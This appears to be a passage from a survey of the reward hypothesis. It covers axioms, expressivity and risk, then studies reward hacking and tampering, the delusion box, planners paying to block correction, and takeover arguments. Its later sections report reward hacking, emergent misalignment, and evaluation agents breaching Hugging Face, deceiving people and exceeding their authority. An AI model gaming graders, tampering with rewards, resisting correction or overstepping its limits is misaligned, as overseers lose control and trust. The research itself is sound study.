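Abel and colleagues also give a method for finding a suitable reward or showing that none exists. It reverses the toymaker's linear program, in which the rewards were known and the frequencies of each action were unknown. Here the rewards are unknown, but the designer can calculate the frequencies for each policy, so a policy's value is linear in the rewards. For a set of acceptable policies, all of them must have the same value. Every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state must have a value lower by at least $\epsilon$. The linear program makes $\epsilon$ as large as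 possible while keeping the rewards within a fixed range. If the largest $\epsilon$ is positive, the program has found a suitable reward. For the van it is zero, so no suitable reward exists.

Comparing only these near neighbours is enough because policy improvement can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its value. A path from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one must pass through one of the neighbours, which the program has already placed below every acceptable policy.

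The computing time grows only polynomially with the length of the designer's statement, but that statement may be very long. With 20 states and 3 actions, there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies to order. The method also requires that rewards can be any numbers. If they can only be 0 or 1, the problem for orders on policies becomes NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

To see how often rewards fail, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, using 200 sets per setting. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Failures therefore also occur outside specially built examples, but these results do not measure how often reward fails to express real goals. People who accept several policies usually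 have a reason that applies to all of them, while random sets have no such reason.

In another experiment, a learner had to reach a goal on a small grid without entering a fire, and 35 per cent of its moves slipped sideways. The designer accepted only two very cautious policies. Q-learning soon found one of them when its reward came from the linear program, but it settled on slightly different behaviour with the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The designed reward worked better because the program that calculated it already had a full description of the environment and the acceptable policies.

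Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the learner will face may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward, even if one exists for each possible environment.

### The axioms behind a reward function

Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by policies because a goal of following a certain policy leaves very little for an intelligent agent to work out. They start instead from preferences over *histories*, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries that produce one history or another by chance. The environment determines which of these lotteries an agent can bring about. The agent should prefer one policy to another if, from some length onward, it prefers the histories that the first policy produces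 to those that the second produces.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified four axioms under which preferences over lotteries can be represented by a single number. Bowling and colleagues adopt these axioms and add a fifth.

| Axiom | Requirement | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | Options that a person cannot compare |
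| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change their order | Limits on expected amounts, and some attitudes to risk |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | A concern so important that even the smallest chance of harming it outweighs any other gain |
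| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before A and B multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | Goals for which the past changes which future is better |

The first four axioms hold exactly when there is a utility function $u$ such that one lottery is better than another when its expected utility is higher. From $u$, one can define a reward. If $h$ is the history so far and $t$ is the next step, the reward for $t$ is the increase in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. These increases add up to the utility of the whole history. But each reward may depend on the entire history before it, so computing it may require a complete memory.

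The fifth axiom makes a Markov reward possible. For every step $t$ there must be a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries $A$ and $B$,

$$p\,(t \cdot A) + (1-p)\,B \;\sim\; p\,(t \cdot B) + (1-p)\,A$$

Here $p$ stands for $1/(1+\gamma(t))$, $t \cdot A$ means step $t$ followed by $A$, and $\sim$ means "equally good". If $\gamma(t)$ is 1, each side is a fair coin toss. The left side gives either $A$ after a delay of one step or $B$ at once, while the right side gives either $B$ after the delay or $A$ at once. The axiom says the person must not care which of the two is delayed, even if $A$ is much better than $B$.

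The theorem follows quickly. Give the empty history a utility of 0, and let $A$ be a history $h$ and $B$ the empty history. Taking expected utilities on both sides and multiplying by $1+\gamma(t)$ gives

$$u(t \cdot h) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

If we call $u(t)$ the reward $r(t)$, this has the form of the Bellman equation for a single history. Conversely, any reward and discount of this kind satisfy all five axioms. Under this reading of "goals and purposes", the reward hypothesis therefore holds for exactly the preferences that satisfy the axioms.

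The idea behind the fifth axiom also has a history in economics. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), Tjalling Koopmans studied preferences over streams of consumption without chance. His *stationarity* condition requires that if two streams begin the same way, dropping the shared beginning and moving the rest forward does not change which stream is better. Together with other conditions, it leads to a discounted sum. In 2022 Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh proposed a similar condition for lotteries, that a shared first step never changes the ranking of what follows. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the first four axioms, their fifth is equivalent to this condition if discount factors above 1 are allowed.

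The discount here may differ from step to step. For example, a factor of 0 can mark the end of an episode, which a single constant factor cannot do. The reward is also unique except for its scale, although behaviour alone leaves many rewards possible. This is because Bowling and colleagues assume that we know how a person compares finite histories with different endings. The shaping terms that could not be detected from an owner's choices would change these comparisons, since they add a potential at the end of a history.

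The van's owner breaks the fifth axiom because which purchase is better in the south depends on the earlier purchase in the north. Buying from B in the south is better if the owner bought from A in the north, but worse if the owner bought from B there.

### A signal that the agent could not compute

The owner could still send the driver a suitable signal by remembering the last purchase and paying 1 whenever the driver changes company and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, either acceptable policy then earns 9 in total, with payments starting at the second visit, and either unacceptable policy earns 0. The driver's policy can still depend on the depot alone, since only the owner needs to remember the last purchase.

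This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns rewards that depend on the depot and the purchase. The new reward is Markov in a larger state that includes the last company used. Abel and several co-authors showed in 2022 that adding states in a similar way resolves this kind of counterexample. The defenders most often answer such objections by enlarging the state.

Bowling and colleagues use a similar distinction to interpret the word "received". If goals are *subjective*, the agent can work out the reward from its own observations. If they are *objective*, the preferences belong to a designer, who may see more than the agent and who supplies the reward. The same theorem covers both cases, but in the second it applies to the designer's observations. It shows that a function representing the preferences exists, which is a result about reward as specification. Sending the function's values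 to an agent is a further step, and an engineer could instead use the function to calculate a policy in advance.

Even when a suitable signal exists, it may be hard to learn from. Watkins and Dayan's proof for Q-learning assumes that the average reward depends only on the learner's state and action. For a driver who records only the depot, the payment for buying from A in the south depends on the last purchase in the north, so the proof doesn't apply. It does apply if the driver's state also includes the last purchase. Keeping track of one extra fact is easy, but Abel and colleagues point out that the number of possible histories grows enormously with their length, so a reward that may depend on all of them is seldom a practical target for learning.

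Enlarging the state can therefore fix a violation of the fifth axiom, though it requires more memory and learning time. If a goal violates one of the first four, no amount of memory gives a reward whose expected total matches the person's preferences.

### Several objectives

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argue that agents should receive a list of numbers, one for each objective. Silver and colleagues had anticipated this idea and replied that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives. But weighted sums exclude some reasonable compromises between objectives.

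Suppose a bus company can choose between three timetables for two villages. The first gives them 10 and 0 buses a day, the second 0 and 10, and the third 4 and 4. If the company scores each timetable by a weighted sum of the two villages' buses, with weights that add up to 1, the first or second timetable scores at least 5, while the third scores 4. No choice of weights ranks the third timetable highest, although a company that cares most about the worse-served village would choose it.

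A defender can answer that a scalar reward need not be a weighted sum. The company could set each timetable's reward to the smaller of its two numbers, which gives 0, 0 and 4. If it sends out buses one at a time, it can keep count of them in the state and give the reward at the end of the day. So the example rules out weighted sums but not the reward hypothesis.

Strict priorities are a harder objection to answer. Suppose a taxi firm puts safety first and cares about speed only when two routes are equally safe. Whatever number it chooses as the penalty for an accident, some risk will be small enough to be worth taking. If that penalty is a million times the penalty for a minute's delay, the firm will accept a one-in-two-million chance of an accident to save a minute. A strict priority rules this out, so it violates the continuity axiom. Defenders of scalar reward may doubt that anyone has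 such a priority, since people who care a lot about safety still drive when they could stay at home.

Multiple rewards can express more tasks than one can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some list of Markov rewards. For the van, the owner could count discounted purchases from each company separately and require at least 4 of each. With a discount factor of 0.9, both acceptable policies give 5.3 from one company and 4.7 from the other, while the unacceptable ones give 10 and 0. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing these extra tasks requires breaking at least one axiom.

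A goal that limits an expected amount can break the independence axiom. Suppose a factory wants the highest expected profit but allows at most half a spill a year on average. Plan A makes a profit of 10 with one certain spill, and plan B makes 4 with none, so the factory has to prefer B. Now suppose a coin toss will decide between the chosen plan and closing for the year, which brings no profit and no spills. Choosing A now gives an average profit of 5 and half a spill, which is allowed, while choosing B gives an average profit of 2. The factory now prefers A, which breaks the axiom because the coin toss mixed both plans with the same alternative.

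The factory will also reverse its choice if it picks A and the coin toss makes a spill certain, because its rule then requires B. Bowling and colleagues find such inconsistency much harder to defend than merely rejecting independence. But a regulator that limits average spills over hundreds of factories may have good reason to accept the inconsistency, because the total hardly varies. The toymaker's bank set a limit of the same kind, and changing his rewards alone couldn't reproduce its effect. A limit on the spills that actually happen is easier to express with rewards, because the factory's state can include a count of them.

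Vamplew and colleagues also argue that animals have several objectives, such as food and water, whose relative importance changes with circumstances. This alone does not require several rewards. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, a single reward depends on what the body lacks, so water is worth more to a thirsty animal.

Their practical argument is stronger. Scalar rewards are a special case of lists of rewards, and a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each objective can adapt quickly when someone changes the priorities. A taxi that has learned only from a combined score has no record of how much of it came from speed and how much from energy use, and it cannot explain which trade-off it made. Somebody still has to weigh the objectives against each other, but that can happen after the learner has gathered its experience. So even an owner whose goal fits into one number may do better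 to give the learner a separate reward for each objective.

### Risk

An agent that maximises expected reward can still be cautious. A person who prefers a certain 50 to an even chance of 0 or 100 may get less from the second 50 than from the first. If the agent's state includes its total so far, the designer can make the reward for each gain equal to the utility it adds for that person. Silver and colleagues probably have such cases in mind when they say that scalar rewards can represent risk-averse utilities.

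*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* uses the Allais paradox to argue that the reward hypothesis excludes some risk-sensitive goals. In a test devised by the French economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain million to a gamble that gives five million with a probability of 10 per cent, one million with 89 per cent and nothing with 1 per cent. The same people often prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of one million replaced by nothing in both options. Under the independence axiom, this change should not affect which option people prefer, so maximizing expected utility cannot produce both preferences.

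Bowling and colleagues respond to such evidence by distinguishing people's behavior from their goals. People do make mistakes about probabilities, but some keep both answers after hearing the explanation because they would bitterly regret losing a guaranteed million, and that isn't obviously a mistake.

Engineers and investors sometimes subtract a penalty for variance from the expected total. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first gets 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first number, so that the total is always 1. The agent must therefore remember the first number. Bowling and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the fifth axiom and solve it by enlarging the state.

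That works for the example, since a designer can reward the agent for making the two numbers differ. But a variance penalty also breaks independence. With a penalty of 1 per unit of variance, a certain 4 is better than a certain 0. An even chance of 4 or 0 has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores −2, below a certain 0. The agent would turn down a chance of winning 4 even though it risked no loss. No reward reproduces this ranking, even with unlimited memory, though one may doubt whether anyone should want a reward that does.

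Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that in most cases a scalar Markov reward cannot express multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks. They also considered *modal* tasks, which depend on what an agent could do as well as on what it does. One such task requires a robot to always be able to get back to its charger. A designer with a map can penalise every place from which there is no way back. But if a door opens from both sides in one building and from only one side in another, the same step through it should be acceptable in the first and forbidden in the second. A reward that depends only on the step cannot make that distinction unless the state includes which building the robot is in.

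### Options that a person cannot compare

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* also disputes completeness. It draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that we cannot compare some values without saying in what respect. A person may have no common measure for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and a breakfast.

Being unable to choose between the walk and the breakfast is different from finding them equally good. If they were equal, adding a slightly better coffee to the breakfast should settle the matter, but many people would still be undecided. A reward function cannot represent this indecision because it gives each option a number. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger, and if they are equal, any increase breaks the tie. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* concludes that researchers should know what rewards exclude and remain open to other ways of describing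 goals, not that they should give up rewards.

A defender of scalar reward can point out that an agent has to act even when its designer cannot compare the options, and that the designer can use a reward without comparing everything. Abel and colleagues allow a partial order on policies and use a linear program to look for a reward that agrees with the designer's comparisons. But any reward they find also assigns values to the remaining policies. If the designer could not choose between two of them, a learner trained on that reward will still favour the one with the higher value.

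## When the signal and the objective come apart

Even when a reward function can express a goal, the learner may work towards something else. The designer may write the function badly, as the workshop's owner did by forgetting the cost of scrapping the old machine. The learner may receive a faulty reading of a correct function, as when the clerk enters 1 instead of 2. Or the learner may interfere with the process that produces the reading.

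*Reward hacking* usually means scoring well in a way the designer did not intend. The Atari agents that looped for small rewards did this, although the game counted their points correctly. *Reward tampering* means changing the process that produces the reward. Many writers use "reward hacking" for both, which makes it harder to say what an experiment has found.

### Disconnecting the cost meter

Suppose the workshop replaces its clerk with a meter that shows the manager the cost of each stage. The costs and the chance of wear are the same as before, the machine starts out good, and there are ten stages without discounting. The manager can also disconnect the meter, which costs 3 and leaves the machine idle for one stage. The meter records that 3 and then reads 0 at every later stage, whatever happens.

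| Plan for ten stages | Total on the meter | Cost by the original table |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the meter alone and replace worn machines as before | 9 | 9 |
| Disconnect the meter at once and never replace the machine | 3 | About 17 |
| Disconnect the meter at once, then replace worn machines as before | 3 | 11 |

The 17 consists of 3 for disconnecting the meter and an expected 14 for running a machine for nine stages without replacing it. The meter shows the same total for the last two plans. A planner that minimises readings therefore disconnects the meter and then has no reason to replace anything. (It can do very slightly better by waiting until the machine is worn. The expected reading is then 2.99, and the true cost is still about 17.)

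A planner that scores outcomes by the original table leaves the meter alone, because disconnecting it brings the cost to at least 11. Both planners have the same information about the workshop and predict that a disconnected meter will read 0. They differ only in whether they treat that reading as the cost.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied a general version of the meter. In their model, everything an agent observes passes through a program that the agent can rewrite, called the *delusion box*. They asked which of four idealised agents would use it. These agents consider every program that might be producing their observations, which no real computer could do, and choose the action with the highest expected utility.

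The reinforcement-learning agent finds its reward, a number from 0 to 1, among its observations, so it can set the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has one and does not use it. Trying the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not trying it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

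$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

It needs to be two-thirds sure that the box exists if it expects to earn 0.5 honestly, and about 91 per cent sure if it expects to earn 0.9.

An agent whose goal is defined by its observations uses the box to give itself observations that satisfy the goal. An agent that tries to predict its observations uses the box to feed itself a simple sequence. Only the agent that seeks knowledge does not use the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself.

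The reinforcement-learning agent has to falsify only its reward and can still observe the rest of the world. That ability becomes important when Ring and Orseau let the environment alter the agent's code. An agent that already gets a reward of 1 at every step can only lose reward by being altered. They argue that, under some simplifying conditions, the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose sole aim is to survive. They call their results "statements" and "arguments" because not all of them have rigorous proofs.

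*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its inputs. (*Wireheading* means stimulating one's own reward directly, as rats did when they pressed a bar to stimulate their brains.) A manager built this way would work out that the machine is probably worn and count a cost of 2, even if the meter reads 0. The model has to be accurate, but an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

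### Readings that are wrong by accident

A reading can also mislead an agent that has not interfered with anything. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, extended the MDP to cover this. In their *corrupt reward MDP*, each state has a true reward $r(s)$, but the agent observes

$$\hat r(s) = C_s\big(r(s)\big)$$

where $C_s$ is whatever the sensor or software does to the reward in that state. Suppose the workshop's meter sticks at 0 whenever the machine is worn. A manager with no other evidence cannot distinguish this from a workshop in which worn machines cost nothing, and will learn never to replace one. The 2017 paper finds that standard methods do badly even under strong simplifying assumptions, and even when the agent tries to allow for corruption.

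One remedy is to give the agent evidence that bypasses the sensor, such as a person's demonstrations. In the workshop, an accountant could report what worn machines cost without looking at the meter. With such data, an agent can sometimes overcome systematic sensor errors completely.

The other remedy is to make the agent optimise less hard by adding randomness. Suppose a robot can settle in any of 100 places. One has a faulty sensor that reads 10 where the true reward is 0, nine have correct readings of 9, and the rest have lower readings. A robot that goes to the highest reading gets a true reward of 0, while one that picks at random among the ten highest gets 8.1 on average. This works only if most of the high readings are correct, and a robot that could tamper with many sensors might make most of them false.

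### Planning by the current reward function

The planner that used the original table follows a principle that Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, call *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function. An ordinary planner predicts future states and adds up the rewards it will receive in them, using whatever function is in force by then. Their planner scores the same predicted states with the function in force now:

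$$\sum_k R_k(s_k) \quad \text{becomes} \quad \sum_k R_{\text{now}}(s_k)$$

Replacing the function with one that always gives the maximum no longer helps, because the present function scores the consequences of doing so.

The principle can also give a planner a reason to resist correction. Suppose the owner is about to add the forgotten scrapping cost, which raises the price of replacement to 6. Over ten stages, the best policy under the corrected table is never to replace the machine. Under the old table, that policy costs 16 instead of 9. A planner that uses the old table and foresees the change would pay up to 7 to stop the owner from making it. Everitt and colleagues consider a planner that acts, each time it plans, as though it will always follow its present function. It therefore has no reason to prevent a change or to bring one about.

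This does not protect the information that goes into the function. If the table lists a charge of 2 for every inspection report marked "worn", a manager who plans by the table can still gain by falsifying the report. To remove that incentive, Everitt and colleagues apply the function to the agent's beliefs about the machine, which is similar to using a utility based on a model of the world. They argue that the two design principles together can remove both incentives to tamper. But the agent must have the function and be able to apply it to predicted states, and a manager who learns only from bills does not have it.

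### What a reward is evidence of

An agent that isn't given the reward function has to infer it from the rewards. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that these rewards are ambiguous. A manager who has always seen a reading of 2 with a worn machine might conclude either that the goal is to avoid worn machines or that it is to avoid high readings. Both explanations fit all past data equally well. If the manager disconnects the meter to find out, the reading drops to 0 while the machine is still worn, which supports the second explanation. No observation can refute that explanation, because the reading is the manager's only evidence about the goal.

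Cohen and colleagues need several assumptions to conclude that this ambiguity leads to tampering. The agent must be at least as good as a person at thinking of explanations, and it must plan rationally, including when to experiment. It must have no strong built-in preference for the intended explanation, and the experiment must have little downside. Its actions must be varied enough to make an intervention possible, which rules out an agent that can only choose moves in a board game. It must also be able to outwit people who try to stop it. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival, because it could always use more resources to make its control of the reward slightly more secure.

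Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies and their concerns about each. One is *myopia*, making the agent care only about the near future. In the workshop, a manager who looks one stage ahead would never pay 3 to disconnect the meter, but would not pay 3 to replace a worn machine either, since running it costs only 2. A manager who looks two stages ahead would find it worthwhile to replace the machine, but disconnecting the meter would then cost exactly the same.

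### Reward as a cause of habits

These arguments concern agents that choose actions by predicting reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes that training with rewards generally produces such agents. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. Turner argues that most trained agents will not be reward optimizers, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those computations need not have been about reward.

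In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever made the robot notice the trash, pick it up and carry it. If the robot later learns that the button changes how it will behave, it still has no obvious motive to press the button itself, because its training strengthened collecting trash rather than seeking button presses. The search element in the pole-balancing program, which kept no record of its reinforcement, is an extreme case of a system that is trained by reinforcement but doesn't seek it.

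Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't mean they will want it, since evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness for its own sake. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. Successful training doesn't show which of these the robot has learned.

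The convergence proof for Q-learning doesn't settle the question, because it assumes that the agent tries every action endlessly. A workshop manager who met this condition would have disconnected the meter many times. Turner points out that a capable agent in the real world would not explore this way, just as a sensible person does not try every drug. Turner accepts that if the agent presses the button early in training, the training will make it more likely to do so again, and recommends keeping the button out of reach.

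Turner later limited the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, such as the update rule for language models described earlier. It does not apply to Ring and Orseau's agents, which are built to maximise predicted reward. The argument is weaker in what it assumes an agent knows when training starts. A robot may learn about trash long before it learns about reward, but a language model has already read about reward, graders and tests. If it reasons about what a grader will reward and then scores well, training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner had not analysed this case in 2022 but has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more plausible.

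### Learned cheating in language models

A language model trained on coding problems can get a high score by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A model that does this may have learned to work out what the grader rewards and produce it, or it may have learned particular tricks that happened to score well. Its behaviour on the training problems is not enough to tell which.

Several studies examine whether such cheating spreads to other behaviour. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained models on documents that described ways to cheat, then on the company's own coding tasks. Besides cheating, the models began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general bad conduct *emergent misalignment*.

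At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the result with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models consistently learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct varied between models and between runs.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov left out the preparatory documents. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, on a varied set of coding tasks and let them discover the cheats themselves. Both learned to cheat reliably and cheated more than before on some new tasks. On six tests of wider misconduct similar to Anthropic's, the scores stayed near zero, apart from one test that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed even before this training. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them directly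 on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the documents in earlier studies may have taught models to treat cheating as one trait of a bad character.

If so, documents that present cheating as acceptable might prevent the wider misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then trained on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, in four runs for each condition. A control group trained on a version of the problems that left no room for cheating. The documents did not prevent the wider misalignment.

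Wider misconduct is poor evidence of reward-seeking, because a model that sabotages work when no score is at stake is not obviously seeking one. Where models cheat is more informative. Yudelson and Ivanov expected that a general drive for reward would raise cheating fairly evenly wherever a model could game its score. Instead, their models cheated readily on tasks like those in training and often failed to look for opportunities elsewhere. In one maze task, a model rarely looked for the file that computed its reward, but when it did, it exploited the file successfully. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a slight tendency to use them. They acknowledge that a stronger drive might also produce uneven cheating in a model that is not very good at finding opportunities.

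### Agents and an evaluation's scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to an early account in The Decoder, they did so to steal solutions. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

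The incident shows that the agents' beliefs about the scorer affected what they did. Within hours they had found a way to produce the required answers, but they held back because they thought the scorer would also check how they had got them. METR's understanding is that it made no such check. A fixed habit of submitting any answer that matches the expected one would not explain this restraint. The scorer was part of an evaluation and did not supply a training reward, so the incident does not show agents trying to obtain one.

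METR also found that some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the other agents. This does not fit a simple picture in which each agent maximises its own score. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI systems to analyse them, though they describe these systems as often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training, so they could not trace the behaviour to particular rewards. In a wider assessment, METR (2026) reports that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to complete the task, or to appear to complete it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

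### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct test so far is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They measure it by changing that belief and checking whether the behaviour changes to match.

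They do so by training the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one version, these say that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones. A second copy of the model gets documents with the preferences reversed. The documents have to set the grader against someone else, because in early trials models that learned one party's preference tended to assume that others shared it. If $R$ is the share of programs that use double quotation marks, the measure is

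$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader: double, users: single}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader: single, users: double})$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p$ is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. A positive result means that the model follows the grader more than the users.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure usually identified the right target, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

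They then applied the method to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 model, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader over users, leadership and an invented European law grew during training, while its preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. A general increase in how readily the model absorbed documents would probably have affected all the comparisons, so the change seems specific to the grader.

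In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 on the log-odds scale. The late model already broke the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it received any documents, so telling it that the grader rewards honesty made the larger difference, even though those documents also said that leadership preferred completion. A fixed habit of finishing tasks at any cost would have produced similar rates in both conditions.

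Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests, again starting from gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned. Knowing how to cheat a test gives a model no reason to change its style when it learns what a grader prefers, so that knowledge does not explain the larger shift.

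This study and Yudelson and Ivanov's test different abilities, so their results need not conflict. Højmark and colleagues tell the model what the grader rewards, while Yudelson and Ivanov leave the model to find out. A model could readily use information about its grader without making much effort to look for it.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have unintended effects on a model, and a result of zero could simply mean the model failed to recall what it read.

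Even a clear positive result does not contradict Turner's account of how training works. Reasoning about the grader may have become common because it often came before high scores, in which case following the grader is itself a learned habit. Turner's "reward optimizer" must also prefer getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, and a choice between quotation marks does not test that preference. The measure cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval only to avoid further changes to its weights.
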